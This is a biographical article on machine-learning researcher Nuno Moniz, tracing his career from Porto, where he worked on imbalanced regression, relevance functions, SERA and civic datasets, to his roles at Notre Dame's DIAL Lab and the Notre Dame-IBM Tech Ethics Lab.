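# Nuno Moniz: career and research from the University of Porto to Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute

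## Who is Nuno Moniz, and how did his career begin?

Nuno Moniz is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on machine learning, particularly models that predict rare but important cases. He is an associate research professor at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He works in its interdisciplinary data science institute, the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society, which he joined in 2022, according to the institute's *Nuno Moniz* page. Before that, he spent well over a decade studying and working in Porto.

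### Studies

Moniz comes from Faial, an island in the Azores. In an interview with Novidades, *Nuno Moniz, the Azorean artificial intelligence researcher in the United States* (2024), he recalled considering music, history and computer engineering, and called computer engineering his oldest love. He studied it at ISEP, the engineering school of the Polytechnic Institute of Porto, which is separate from the University of Porto. His final project, under Björn Andersson, was on estimating the number of devices in a wireless sensor network. In October 2008 he joined the Polytechnic's real-time computing centre on a small research scholarship.

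Moniz gave 2009 as his graduation year on his old Porto home page, but his entry in Ciência Vitae, Portugal's public database of researchers' CVs, lists 2 February 2010. He probably finished the work in 2009 and the school registered the degree in 2010.

He completed a master's at the same school on 14 November 2012, with a mark of 17 out of 20 and a merit diploma. Fátima Rodrigues supervised the thesis. Luís Torgo, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Porto, was one of the examiners and later supervised Moniz's doctorate.

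The Foundation for Science and Technology (FCT), Portugal's public research funder, paid for the doctorate with a grant that ran from June 2013 to May 2017. During that time Moniz made two research visits abroad, working with Allan Tucker at Brunel University in London in July 2015 and with Magdalini Eirinaki at San Jose State University in California from October to December that year. The second visit led to further collaboration, and his University of Porto page lists several papers with Eirinaki, the last from 2017. He received the doctorate on 18 July 2017, for a thesis on predicting which few items of web content will become very popular.

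Moniz's CV lists him as first runner-up in the Fraunhofer Portugal Challenge 2017 for his thesis. The newspaper Novidades reported that he won, but the CV is more likely to be right, since he would have little reason to understate a prize. The following year, the Legislative Assembly of the Azores passed a vote of praise for him.

### INESC TEC and the university

Moniz did his doctoral research at INESC TEC, the Institute for Systems and Computer Engineering, Technology and Science, and stayed there afterwards. The institute is based in Porto and has 13 research centres, with sites as far away as Madeira. Moniz belonged to its Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence and Decision Support (LIAAD). INESC TEC's *Laboratório de Inteligência Artificial e Apoio à Decisão* lists applied projects in areas such as wind-power forecasting, water quality and property valuation.

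INESC TEC and the University of Porto share people, although the institute is not a department of the university. Doctoral students can do their research at INESC TEC and receive their degrees from the university, as Moniz did. He later worked as a researcher at the institute while teaching in the university's computer science department, and he listed both affiliations on his papers. The overlap includes senior management, as Alípio Jorge, who coordinates artificial intelligence at INESC TEC, became a vice-rector of the university in June 2026.

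Moniz started as a postdoctoral researcher at the institute on 1 September 2017. On 7 October 2020 he moved to a research contract on an FCT-funded project to build an adaptive, intelligent and distributed assurance platform. He also worked on port services for the European Space Agency and on tracking underground trains with the motion sensors in mobile phones.

From July 2018 he coordinated the Data Science Hub, INESC TEC's point of contact for companies that wanted to use its data science. Several of the master's theses he supervised in those years also dealt with business problems, such as billing errors, payment defaults and call-centre operations.

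He began teaching at university before he had his doctorate. His course on fraud detection, for master's students in information security, dates from February 2017, according to Ciência Vitae. That September he became an invited assistant professor, and over the next few years he taught programming and algorithms. He also gave courses on machine learning and explainable AI to the Portuguese securities regulator. In December 2018 he gave a talk titled "Machine Learning is Gullible, Insecure and Inefficient" at a Porto data science meetup. The title fits the interests listed on his old home page, which included secure and energy-efficient machine learning.

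Ciência Vitae still lists the research contract, the teaching post and the Data Science Hub role as current, but all three ended in or around 2022. The exact dates are unclear.

### Imbalanced learning

Much of Moniz's research in Porto was on imbalanced learning, which is machine learning for problems where the cases that matter most are rare in the data. Card fraud is an example. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent, and wants a model to detect the fraud. A model that labels every payment legitimate is right 99.8% of the time but is useless, because it catches no fraud. The bank would very likely prefer a model that catches 15 of the 20 frauds and raises 100 false alarms, even though it makes 105 mistakes instead of 20 and its accuracy is therefore lower, at 98.95%.

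Ordinary training goes wrong for the same reason that the accuracy score does. A learning algorithm typically adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the examples, and 20 frauds contribute very little to an average over 10,000 payments. Without a correction, the algorithm will tend towards something like the useless model. Researchers therefore have to give the rare cases more weight in the data and the training or in the way they score the result, and preferably in both, since a bad score will hide any improvement from the training.

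Moniz came to the problem of predicting rare cases through online news, where most items attract little attention and a few attract a great deal. In his thesis abstract, on a Dalhousie University page, he argued that standard measures overstate how well models predict the few popular items. LIAAD had already run a project on detecting rare cases with limited resources, from 2008 to 2011, before he arrived. In September 2017 he co-organised an international workshop on imbalanced domains in Skopje, and a year later he helped run the second one in Dublin.

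### Civic data

Moniz began building datasets and tools about Portuguese politics and law before this research, and continued alongside it. The earliest was his master's project. Portugal published its laws in the official gazette as PDF files, which a program can't easily search or link together. In *Request for help*, a message to a mailing list on open legislation, Moniz (2011) asked whether anyone had managed to extract text from two-column pages.

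A year later, Moniz (2012) presented a system in *Bridging the gap between closed and open data* that covered every step from the PDF to an app. It processes each document in two ways. One uses the geometry of the page to recover the lines of text. The other reads the PDF's underlying code and groups pieces of text by their assigned font, which helps because headings and body text usually have different fonts. Moniz and Rodrigues (2012) noted in *Extracting Structure, Text and Entities from PDF Documents of the Portuguese Legislation* that similar methods had mainly relied on font size. The system then merges the two results and applies rules about the layout of gazette documents to produce a labeled file that a program can read.

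The extracted information went into an ontology, a formal scheme of concepts and the relations between them. Moniz kept it small and abstract so that it would not depend on one country, language or jurisdiction. Outside developers could query the collection through a web service, and ordinary users could look up, for instance, which documents refer to a given ministerial order through an Android app.

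The official gazette itself changed little. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Legislation* (2014), an entry Moniz helped submit to an index of open government data, rated Portuguese legislation only 45% open. The gazette had a new website by then, but full-text search and versions other than PDF still required a paid subscription.

His next civic project was a dataset on all 776 ministers and junior ministers in Portugal's first 19 constitutional governments, released in *Relational Data on Members of Portuguese Governments (1976–2014)* (Moniz and Campos, 2015). Despite the title, the data stop in July 2013. Moniz and Adriano Campos, of the University of Coimbra, spent a year collecting 6,670 links between these people and companies, universities, parties and other organisations. They used only public sources, mainly the press, institutional records and the justice ministry's company register,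 and checked each other's entries. They left out clubs and interest groups because they lacked reliable information on them. The work contributed to *Os Burgueses*, a 2014 book by Francisco Louçã, João Teixeira Lopes and Jorge Costa.

Louçã, an economist at the University of Lisbon, then joined Moniz and two LIAAD researchers, Márcia Oliveira and Renato Soeiro, to study the same people as a social network. Their 2016 paper, *Empirical Analysis of the Portuguese Governments Social Network*, links two politicians if they had been in government together, attended the same school or held office in the same organisation. The more of these they shared, the stronger the link. The paper builds one cumulative network for each government to show how the structure grew.

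By 2013 the average member had ties to 187 others and could reach anyone in the network in about two steps. About half of the ties crossed party lines. Even with the most central fifth of members removed, any two of the rest were still at most three steps apart. Moniz and colleagues placed the turning point in the mid-1980s, around the only government in which the two largest parties, the Socialists and the Social Democrats, had shared power.

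Some of this closeness follows from the definition of a tie, which connects everyone in a government to everyone else in it. This contributes a good deal to the most striking result, a group of 246 politicians who all have ties to one another, and the paper describes the high clustering as expected for that reason.

The figures on business links don't have this problem. Of the 776 members, 415 (53.5%) had a corporate connection at some point. Among the 24 members who appeared in the study's rankings of the most central, the share was 71%. The study also reported a "promotion effect", meaning that in most cases economic connections grew after time in government. That is suggestive, but the data cover only people who held office, and successful professionals may well gain board seats as they get older whether or not they have been ministers. Moniz and colleagues said they were not proposing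 a causal theory.

Moniz compiled another dataset by himself, on Portugal's parliamentary election of 6 October 2019. The authorities publish results online during the count, but there was no public information on the order in which they had arrived, which forecasters need to predict the outcome from a partial count. Moniz (2019), in *Real-time 2019 Portuguese Parliament Election Results Dataset*, described a script that fetched the national results and those of 20 voting districts every five minutes. It collected 21,643 records on 27 parties over 4 hours and 25 minutes.

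Moniz intended the dataset to be used to predict the final number of seats as early as possible and with high confidence. For each moment of the count, it includes the seats each party would have won on the votes so far under the D'Hondt method, the formula Portugal uses to turn votes into seats. A forecasting model is useful only if it predicts the final result more accurately than this calculation. Moniz also wanted results for individual parishes, but he thought the 3,092 separate requests needed would put too heavy a load on the official website on election night. He collected the parish results in December instead and released them alongside the main dataset.

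The project that reached furthest beyond research was meuParlamento.pt ("my Parliament"), a mobile app that he built with Tomás Amaro and Arian Pasquali, a fellow researcher with ties to INESC TEC and the university. The app shows the user ten bills that the Portuguese parliament has already voted on (Moniz, Pasquali and Amaro, *meuParlamento.pt*, 2019). The user swipes right to vote for a bill, left to vote against it, and up or down to abstain. Reaching the tenth bill takes little more than a minute, and the app then shows which parties voted most like the user. It also gives the background to each vote, including the text of the bill, news stories from the time and the website of the party that proposed it, shown as closely as possible to how it looked on the day.

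All of this material came from Arquivo.pt, a public archive of web pages going back to 1996, because many of the original pages were no longer online. The oldest bill in the app dates from 2005. Moniz and his partners said they wanted to narrow a growing gap between citizens and politics, and pointed to abstention in Portuguese elections, which had risen from 8.5% in 1975 to 44.1% in 2015. They wrote this before the app stores had approved the app, so they were describing the social impact they hoped it would have.

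The app, meuParlamento.pt, won two awards. In 2019 it took first place among 23 entries in Arquivo.pt's annual competition for work that uses its collection. The prime minister, António Costa, announced the result on 8 July, and FCCN's *Conhecidos os vencedores do Prémio Arquivo.pt 2019* (2019) put the prize at €10,000. The app then won the government and citizen engagement category in the Portuguese round of the World Summit Awards, an international competition for digital projects, and WSA Portugal's *2019 Winners* page also lists it as a global winner. Moniz dates the second award to January 2020.

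## What did he work on in Porto with Luís Torgo and Paula Branco?

In Porto, Moniz worked mostly on imbalanced regression, in which a model predicts a number and the values that matter most are rare. His closest collaborators were Luís Torgo, his doctoral supervisor, and Paula Branco and Rita Ribeiro, who were already working with Torgo on rare values.

Regression makes the problem harder because the important cases have no clear cutoff. A bank knows which payments count as fraud, but no exact number of shares makes a news story "very popular". The group therefore needed a way to describe which values matter, and methods for training and scoring models that take those values into account.

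### The thesis

In his thesis, *Prediction and Ranking of Highly Popular Web Content* (2017), Moniz tried to predict which news stories would become very popular, early enough for a news site to recommend them. Early prediction matters because most stories fade within a couple of days, and by then anyone can see which ones did well.

He collected two datasets on four topics: the economy, Microsoft, Obama and Palestine. For the first, he queried Google News every 20 minutes from March to October 2015, saved the top 100 stories each time and counted how often people tweeted each one over two days. This gave him 81,469 stories. Twitter then withdrew the function he had used for counting, so he used Facebook, Google+ and LinkedIn for the second dataset, which runs from November 2015 to July 2016. It has 93,239 stories from Google News and Yahoo! News, only 2,702 of which appeared on both.

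Popularity was very uneven. In the second dataset, 58% of the stories got no shares on LinkedIn, while the most popular one there got 20,341. On Facebook the maximum was 49,211.

Moniz used a deliberately naive model to show how this affects an average error. He took 100 stories from one Google News ranking and generated random predictions close to the median number of tweets. The predictions used no information about the individual stories and missed all the widely tweeted ones, yet they scored 0.1 on his version of normalised mean squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

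The same thing happened with real models. For Facebook shares of stories about Palestine, a model that used only temporal features had a lower typical error than one that used metadata (a root mean squared error of 276 against 318). But it scored zero on a measure designed for highly popular stories, while the metadata model scored 0.285. Someone choosing the model with the lower typical error would have picked the one that was no use for finding highly popular stories.

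That second measure is a version of the F-score, which combines precision (the share of predicted hits that are real) with recall (the share of real hits that the model finds). Moniz's version also accounts for how far off the predicted number is. He adapted it from Ribeiro's earlier work on utility-based regression, which scores predictions by their usefulness. Her framework was meant for predictions that trigger a decision, such as whether to block a payment, and didn't entirely suit ranking news.

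The thesis then covers prediction, both at publication and after the first shares. For stories that already had some shares, Moniz proposed two methods that compare a new story with earlier ones. Because early share counts are sparse, he also combined these methods with predictions made at publication. For new stories without shares, he changed the training data, which brought modest gains. With a linear model and Twitter data, adding synthetic examples of popular stories raised the F-score from 0.239 to 0.303 for stories about Obama and from 0.502 to 0.538 for those about Microsoft, but barely changed it for the economy or Palestine. The average error rose slightly on all four topics.

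*A framework for recommendation of highly popular news lacking social feedback*, also from 2017, deals with the same problem of ranking stories that have few or no shares yet. Moniz wrote it with Torgo, Branco and Magdalini Eirinaki, his host in California.

In the last part of the thesis, Moniz tested how well each model ranked the most popular stories in its top ten, giving less credit for older stories. One of his combined models did best overall. On Google News his methods had a statistically significant advantage, but on Yahoo! News they did not clearly beat a simple baseline or an older method that multiplies the early share count by a constant. He also merged the rankings for Facebook, Google+ and LinkedIn, and the merged list usually matched each platform's actual ranking better than the model built for that platform.

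The ranking results are probably the best evidence for his argument about average error, because they come from a test separate from the measure designed for popular stories. In that test too, the models with the lowest average error were not among the best. Moniz called the results "still far from optimal" and noted that he had tested everything on stored data rather than on a live stream of news.

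### The relevance function

The thesis and most of the group's later work depend on a relevance function, which gives every possible target value an importance between 0 and 1. For news, a typical number of shares might have a relevance of 0 and a very high number a relevance of 1, with relevance rising smoothly in between.

Torgo and Ribeiro introduced the idea in 2007. In her Porto doctorate, completed in 2011, Ribeiro developed a way to construct the functions. Ribeiro and Moniz credit both works in *Imbalanced regression and extreme value prediction* (2020) and add a new automatic method.

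Ideally, someone who knows the subject sets a few points by hand. Ribeiro and Moniz give the example of nitrogen dioxide on a road in Oslo. They treat 150 micrograms per cubic metre as dangerous and give it a relevance of 1, while the annual guideline of 40 gets 0. An algorithm then draws a smooth curve through the points, keeping it between 0 and 1.

Often there are no such rules, so the automatic method takes the points from a boxplot of the data. A boxplot has a box around the middle half of the values and "whiskers" on either side that mark the range of normal values. The method gives the median a relevance of 0 and the ends of the whiskers a relevance of 1. If only high values matter, as with popular news, the lower end also gets 0.

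Suppose the median story has 10 shares and the upper whisker ends at 110. The curve is flat at both ends, so its height between them is 3s² − 2s³, where s is the fraction of the way from 10 to 110. A story with 35 shares is a quarter of the way along and has a relevance of about 0.16. One with 60 shares has a relevance of 0.5, and any story above 110 has a relevance of 1.

Ribeiro's original method used the standard boxplot, whose whiskers extend up to 1.5 times the width of the box. This works badly for lopsided data such as share counts, because it labels too many values as extreme. The 2020 paper replaced it with an existing variant that adjusts the whiskers using the medcouple, a measure of skew. When the medcouple (MC) is positive, the upper limit becomes:

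Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3MC) × IQR

Here Q3 is the top of the box and IQR is its width. With no skew, the whisker can extend the usual 1.5 box widths. A medcouple of 0.5 raises that limit to about 6.7, so far fewer stories count as extreme.

In the Oslo example, the automatic method put full relevance at 116 micrograms, reasonably close to the 150 set by hand. It did less well on particle pollution. Ribeiro and Moniz compared its results with World Health Organization guidelines, using data from Beijing, rural Germany and Oslo, and concluded that it matches expert judgement only when the sample happens to have the right distribution. A boxplot of Beijing's air can show which days were unusual for Beijing, but that isn't enough to identify the dangerous ones.

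### Resampling and boosting

The group also used relevance to change the training data. Torgo, Ribeiro and colleagues (2013), in *SMOTE for regression*, had already adapted resampling to numeric targets, with Branco as one of the authors. Moniz, Branco and Torgo extended it to time series in a 2016 conference paper and a longer journal article in 2017. The thesis uses the same family of methods:

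1. Calculate the relevance of each training example and choose a threshold, for instance 0.9. Examples above it count as rare and the rest as normal.
2. Rebalance the data by removing some normal examples (undersampling), copying rare ones (oversampling), or creating synthetic rare ones while removing some normal ones. To make a synthetic example, the algorithm picks a rare case and a similar rare case and generates a new one somewhere between them.
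3. Add a temporal bias, so that recent examples are more likely to end up in the new training set than old ones.
4. Optionally, favour examples with higher relevance as well.

The third step is the main addition for time series. Ordinary resampling picks examples at random, regardless of their order. But patterns in a time series change, so last week's spike in electricity demand may help predict the next one better than a spike from five years ago.

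In the thesis, Moniz tested these methods on 16 combinations of topic and social network. The temporal bias helped only some of the time. For a linear model on Twitter data, it gave a slightly better F-score than plain undersampling on the topic of Obama (0.305 against 0.302), but a lower one on Microsoft (0.516 against 0.530). Resampling made more difference than the choice of resampling method, at least in these cases.

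Mariana Oliveira, who had shared an office with Moniz during their doctorates, later led an extension to data that vary in both space and time. She, Moniz, Torgo and Vítor Santos Costa tested it on ten sets of measurements from different locations and found an advantage over random resampling.

In 2018 Moniz combined resampling with boosting, working with Ribeiro, Vítor Cerqueira (another office-mate) and Nitesh Chawla of Notre Dame. Boosting trains a series of models, each giving more weight to the examples that the previous ones got wrong. When the values of interest are rare, the later models may have too few examples to learn much from. *SMOTEBoost* (Chawla, Lazarevic and colleagues, 2003) had dealt with this in classification by adding synthetic rare examples during boosting. The 2018 paper extended the method to regression. Moniz also released *ReBoost* (2021), an R package with several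 versions of it.

In "No Free Lunch in imbalanced learning" (2021), Moniz and Hugo Monteiro asked whether any of the many methods available by then was best. The title refers to a set of theorems which show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm does better than any other. A resampling method followed by a learning algorithm is itself a learning algorithm, so the same limit applies to it, and no method can be the right default for every imbalanced dataset.

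The average in the theorems includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern, which nobody will want to solve, so one method can still be consistently better for, say, electricity demand. But the theorems do rule out choosing a method without any assumptions about the data. The same year, Moniz and Cerqueira published a paper on automating the choice of method for classification with meta-learning, which uses results from earlier datasets to suggest a method for a new one.

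### SERA

The F-score in the thesis needs a threshold between relevant and irrelevant values, and it ignores errors when both the true and predicted values fall below that threshold. A model could therefore score well while predicting most of the data poorly.

Ribeiro and Moniz proposed a replacement in 2020, the squared error-relevance area, or SERA. They first define SERₜ as the sum of squared errors over the cases with a relevance of at least t:

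SERₜ = Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², for all cases i with φ(yᵢ) ≥ t

Here yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and φ the relevance function. At t = 0 the sum includes every case, and as t rises the less relevant ones drop out. SERA is the area under the resulting curve:

SERA = ∫₀¹ SERₜ dt

A lower SERA is better. A simpler way to calculate it is to multiply each squared error by the relevance of the true value and add up the results. This works because a case with a relevance of 0.3 stays in the sum while t goes from 0 to 0.3 and then drops out, so it adds 0.3 times its squared error to the area.

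Take four articles, of which only the last became popular, and two models that predict their shares:

| Article | Relevance | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 5 |

Model A has a mean squared error of 400 / 4 = 100, and model B has (225 + 225 + 225 + 25) / 4 = 175, so A is better by that measure. SERA counts only the fourth article, which gives 400 for A and 25 for B, so B is the better model for an editor looking for the next big story.

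The example also shows a problem with SERA. Model B could be wrong by 1,000 shares on each of the first three articles and its score would still be 25. Ribeiro and Moniz say that SERA keeps some weight on ordinary cases and so guards against models that predict extremes everywhere, but this holds only for cases with relevance above 0. When only high values matter, their automatic method gives a relevance of 0 to everything at or below the median, about half the data, so SERA doesn't penalize false alarms on those cases.

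This doesn't seem to have done much harm in their experiments. They trained 30 models on each of 34 datasets and compared the best model by SERA with the best by mean squared error. These were different models on 12 datasets. On average, the models selected using SERA had smaller errors on cases with a relevance above roughly 0.1 and did slightly worse on the most ordinary ones.

Some of that advantage was guaranteed, because Ribeiro and Moniz used the same test data to pick the best models under each measure and to compare them. In a second, more demanding experiment, they used SERA to tune models on the training data alone and compared the results with the best models from the first experiment. Counting a difference of up to 1% as a match, they put the probability of matching or beating those models at 66% with a standard grid search and 54% with a faster search method called Hyperband.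 So SERA is usable for choosing a model in advance, though it is far from infallible.

The curve also shows where models differ, which a single score would hide. In one comparison, a random forest had a much lower mean squared error than a rival model (723 against 1,033), but their SERA scores were almost the same, at 416 and 414. The curves showed that this was because the rival was better on cases with a relevance above 0.3.

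Ribeiro and Moniz released the methods in an R package, *IRon*, which includes the automatic relevance functions and SERA, according to its R-universe page. Ribeiro (2022) presented the subject in *Imbalanced Regression and Extreme Value Prediction* at a Télécom Paris seminar in March. That year she, Aníbal Silva and Moniz also used SERA to train models, not just to choose between them. In tests on 36 datasets, these models predicted extreme values better than the standard versions.

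### Who decides what is relevant?

One objection is that the results depend on who sets the relevance function. In the four-article example, model B does better than model A because the first three articles have a relevance of 0. If their relevance were 0.5, A would still score 400 and B would score 362.5, which is close. At 0.6, A would do better. A researcher could choose a function that favours a preferred method, even without meaning to.

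The automatic method makes this kind of tinkering harder, since the data determine the function. But it also assumes that the most unusual values are the most important, which is a judgement. Using mean squared error involves a judgement too, because it implicitly gives every value the same relevance. Hardly anyone would defend that choice for air pollution or fraud if they had to make it explicitly.

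Nuno Costa and Moniz responded to the objection in *Robustness Evaluation of Regression Tasks with Skewed Domain Preferences* (2022). They treated the preferences as uncertain and looked at how different levels of relevance affect the conclusions of an experiment. If the same model performs best under a wide range of plausible functions, the exact choice of function matters little, but if the best model keeps changing, the user needs to know that before relying on the result. They published a conference paper on the same problem in 2023.

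This seems like the right response, although it can only show that a decision about relevance matters. Someone who knows the subject still has to make that decision.

### The group

Torgo had the broadest influence on Moniz. He helped create the framework of utility and relevance, supervised Moniz's thesis and co-wrote most of his early papers on news and rare values. Ribeiro provided the theory of relevance functions and was first author of the SERA paper. Moniz thanked her and Branco in his thesis for letting him "pick their brain".

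Branco's main contribution was in resampling. Besides the time-series papers with Moniz, she led work on SMOGN, a method that combines two earlier ways of generating rare examples. Branco, Torgo and Ribeiro (2017) reported that it had advantages over other approaches, especially with random forests and one type of regression model. Moniz did not co-author the paper, but he co-edited the workshop proceedings in which it appeared.

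Torgo is now at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, and Branco is at the University of Ottawa. They and Moniz kept working together through the workshop series on imbalanced domains. After the first two meetings, in Skopje and Dublin, it returned in Bilbao in 2021, Grenoble in 2022 and Turin in 2023, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography. All three were among the organisers every time. Torgo's name came first on the prefaces for 2017 and 2018, and Moniz's from 2021 onwards.

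All three also helped organise a 2018 workshop on cost-sensitive learning, which treats some prediction errors as more serious than others. In 2023 Branco and Moniz ran a workshop on machine learning in cybersecurity with Guy-Vincent Jourdan.

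## What has he done at Notre Dame, and what has he said about AI?

Moniz joined the University of Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute in 2022 as an associate research professor. He had already worked with Nitesh Chawla, who directs the institute, on the 2018 paper that extended SMOTEBoost to regression. At Notre Dame, Moniz has helped run Chawla's research group. Starting in late 2023, he also helped lead an IBM-funded technology ethics programme for more than a year.

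### The Lucy Family Institute and the DIAL Lab

The Lucy Family Institute opened in autumn 2020 with a $25 million gift from Robert and Sara Lumpkins. Its researchers use data science to work on social problems, such as lead poisoning among local children and online opioid trafficking. The institute's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022-23* counted 27 faculty and staff, plus 154 affiliates, mostly from other parts of the university, including 35 from arts and letters and 34 from engineering. The University of Porto was one of the institute's international partners.

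Chawla, a professor of computer science, is the institute's founding director. He also leads the institute's Data, Inference, Analytics, and Learning (DIAL) Lab, which works on machine learning, data science and networks. Learning from imbalanced data is one of the lab's main subjects, as it was for Moniz in Porto. Between 2007 and mid-2023, the lab took on 39 doctoral students (28 of whom had graduated), 11 postdocs and 52 undergraduate researchers.

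Moniz was the DIAL Lab's associate director by mid-2023. The institute said his main objective in the post was to help students reach their full potential, so mentoring seems to be a large part of the job.

He also worked on two projects that won internal university grants that year. Alison Cheng, a psychologist, led one on building trustworthy and fair AI systems for education. Chawla led the other, with Moniz and Jaron Porciello as co-leaders. They planned to create an "ND Index on AI for Humanity" to measure the social impact of AI research.

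In July 2026 Notre Dame announced the Data, AI, and Computing Initiative, which coordinates research, teaching and technical support in these fields across the campus. It includes the Lucy Family Institute, a separate initiative on AI for science and several "labs in residence", according to NDWorks' *Notre Dame launches Data, AI, and Computing Initiative*. It also has a new unit of software engineers and data scientists to support researchers. Chawla directs the initiative as well as the institute and the DIAL lab. Moniz's management role is in the lab, and the university still lists him as its associate director on the initiative's website.

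### The Tech Ethics Lab

Moniz's other management job was at the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, or Tech Ethics Lab, which the university and the company launched in June 2020. IBM committed $20 million over ten years, according to the lab's *About Us* page. Much of the lab's work is funding other people's research and bringing academics together with business and government.

The university named Moniz managing director of the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab on 1 November 2023, according to Garry (2023) in *ND-TEC and Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announce new leadership*. The lab was then the applied arm of the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, which connected about 30 faculty members from different departments. Garry writes that Moniz reported to Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who had just become the center's acting director, and kept his post at the DIAL Lab. Later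 announcements call him both "director" and "managing director", apparently for the same job.

The fullest description of Moniz's job as lab director comes from an advert for his successor, although the university may have changed the job by then. According to the University of Notre Dame's *ND-IBM Tech Ethics Lab Director* (2025), the director sets the lab's strategy, manages its budget, leads the selection of grant projects, organises an annual event and is the main contact between the university and IBM.

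This arrangement raises a question about the lab's independence, because IBM sells AI systems and has equal representation with Notre Dame on the lab's steering committee. The director's job, according to the advert, included keeping the lab's work in line with "both academic and corporate objectives". The lab has funded critical research, including projects on bias in language models and on helping ordinary users find harmful behaviour. But a sponsor can accept criticism of large models in general more easily than of its own products.

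### Grants

The lab's largest programme under Moniz was a round of grants in April 2024 on the ethics of large-scale models. These are AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, that developers train on very large datasets and can adapt to many tasks. The money went to 17 projects chosen from an international call for proposals. The lab's *Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab awards more than $900,000* put the total at almost $1 million, and its *2024 CFP Projects* (2025) gave the exact figure as $942,117, or about $55,000 per project.

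One team, from the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Colombia, worked on a system that answers questions about the documents of the country's truth commission. Researchers in Munich used theatre to communicate research on AI ethics, and the Pranava Institute worked on a guide for officials who want to use generative AI in public services. Eleven teams finished by the end of 2024, and the other six continued into 2025.

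The amount of money was not new, as the lab had awarded a similar sum in 2023. The main change was that it paired each outside team with someone at Notre Dame. The grants then became much smaller:

| Year | Theme | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Auditing AI | 19 | More than $930,000 |
| 2024 | Ethics of large-scale models | 17 | $942,117 |
| 2025 | Human-AI collaboration | 6 | $345,000 |
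| 2026 | Dignity and agency at work | 5 | Up to $100,000 in the first phase |

The lab received 99 applications for the six grants in 2025, so lack of interest doesn't explain that year's drop. The lab said it was changing its strategy to focus on other kinds of collaboration.

One of these was already under way. In May 2024 the lab announced almost $300,000 in funding for ten projects that paired Notre Dame faculty with IBM researchers to study the ethical problems of large language models. Together with the April grants, this funding came to about $1.24 million, or roughly 60% of the $2 million a year that IBM's commitment averages.

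Moniz himself was the Notre Dame partner on two of the 17 projects from the April round. Jasna Ćurković Nimac, of the Catholic University of Croatia, led the project on how language models affect collective memory. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, of Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain, led the other, on "unlearning", or removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model.

He was also on three of the ten IBM projects, according to the Lucy Family Institute's *Notre Dame Faculty and IBM Research Partner to Advance Research in Ethics*. They dealt with explaining the output of AI models, auditing models and assessing their risks, and designing the next generation of models. The Tech Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* adds an eleventh project, on how people can delegate work to AI agents while keeping appropriate oversight. Moniz was also the Notre Dame researcher on that project,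 so he worked on four of the eleven, more than anyone else at the university.

The IBM projects ended in December 2025. By the lab's count, the teams had produced 21 papers and five open tools, benchmarks or datasets. Those totals cover all eleven projects, so Moniz deserves only part of the credit.

### Events

On 19 April 2024 the lab held its first hackathon, a half-day competition for more than 30 Notre Dame students. The subject was the return companies get from spending on AI ethics. Researchers at Notre Dame and IBM had written a framework with three kinds of return: economic gains, intangible gains, and "real options", meaning capabilities that may become valuable later. The students had to turn these into formulas in code and look for returns the framework had missed. Moniz was one of four judges, according to Walton (2024) in *Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab Hosts Hackathon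 on ROI of Ethical AI*. The winning team received $3,000 to share and a day at IBM's headquarters.

Such a formula might, for example, compare what a bank spends on checking a lending model for bias with what it can expect to save in fines. Suppose the check costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $5 million fine from 10% to 4%. The expected saving is 6% of $5 million, or $300,000, which is $100,000 more than the check cost. That could persuade a finance director who has no particular interest in ethics.

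But if the fine were only $3 million, the expected saving would be $180,000 and the check would lose money, even though a biased model would do applicants just as much harm. Including reputation and future capabilities can strengthen the case for the check, but these are harder to measure, and the total could still be negative. This kind of calculation is useful for winning a budget, but it is a poor way to decide whether a company should treat people fairly.

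The same framework featured in a conference on responsible AI in finance that the lab hosted in early November 2024. Speakers included IBM's chief financial officer, Jim Kavanaugh, who wanted governments to "regulate the risk, not the algorithms", and the chief AI officer of the US Treasury, Todd Conklin, who called for shared terminology. Moniz doesn't appear in the Lucy Family Institute's account of the event, *Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab draws industry leaders to campus*. He may well have helped to organise it, but his role is unclear.

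He had a more visible role at the lab's Tech Ethics Forum on 22 and 23 January 2025, where the teams from the 2024 grants presented their work. Moniz and Adam Kronk, of Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, opened and closed the forum, and on the second morning they reviewed the first day's discussions. The six panels covered reliability, responsible development, work, education, memory and history, and regulation. The two lead researchers from the April round who had partnered with Moniz were both on panels.

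### His successor

The January forum's programme still lists Moniz in the lab's administration, but without the title of director. The following month the university advertised the job, with applications open until 23 February 2025. Megan McDermott succeeded him as Notre Dame's director of the lab at some point between then and March 2026.

The Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society now describes Moniz as the former director of the ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab. The lab's *Administration and Steering Committee* page listed Megan McDermott as director by March 2026. Walton's *Megan McDermott joins ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab as new Notre Dame director* is undated, but McDermott seems more likely to have started in 2025, since the university was already recruiting that February. It is unclear whether Moniz stayed until she arrived.

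Notre Dame seems to have wanted a different kind of director this time. It advertised a full-time post that required at least five years of administrative or leadership experience, with experience in a research environment only "a plus". McDermott, whose background is in anthropology, came from the university's institute for global development, where she had worked on putting research into practice. Moniz was a machine-learning researcher who held another management post while he was director. McDermott shares the leadership with Sara Berger, who directs IBM's side of the lab.

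### What he has said about AI

In 2020, two years after his Porto talk on how "gullible" machine learning is, Moniz gave another titled "Between Hype and Reality". Both titles suggest some scepticism about the technology, but they don't show what he argued.

When he was appointed to the Tech Ethics Lab in November 2023, he said that the growing use of AI in society brought both opportunities and challenges. He called on people to "redouble our attention to discussing, researching and promoting applied tech ethics", and thought the lab could be a leader in this.

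In April 2024 he called the research on large-scale models "urgent and practical" and said he hoped the partnerships between Notre Dame and other institutions would last. The next month he welcomed the IBM projects as a chance to study the social challenges of language models at every stage from design to widespread use.

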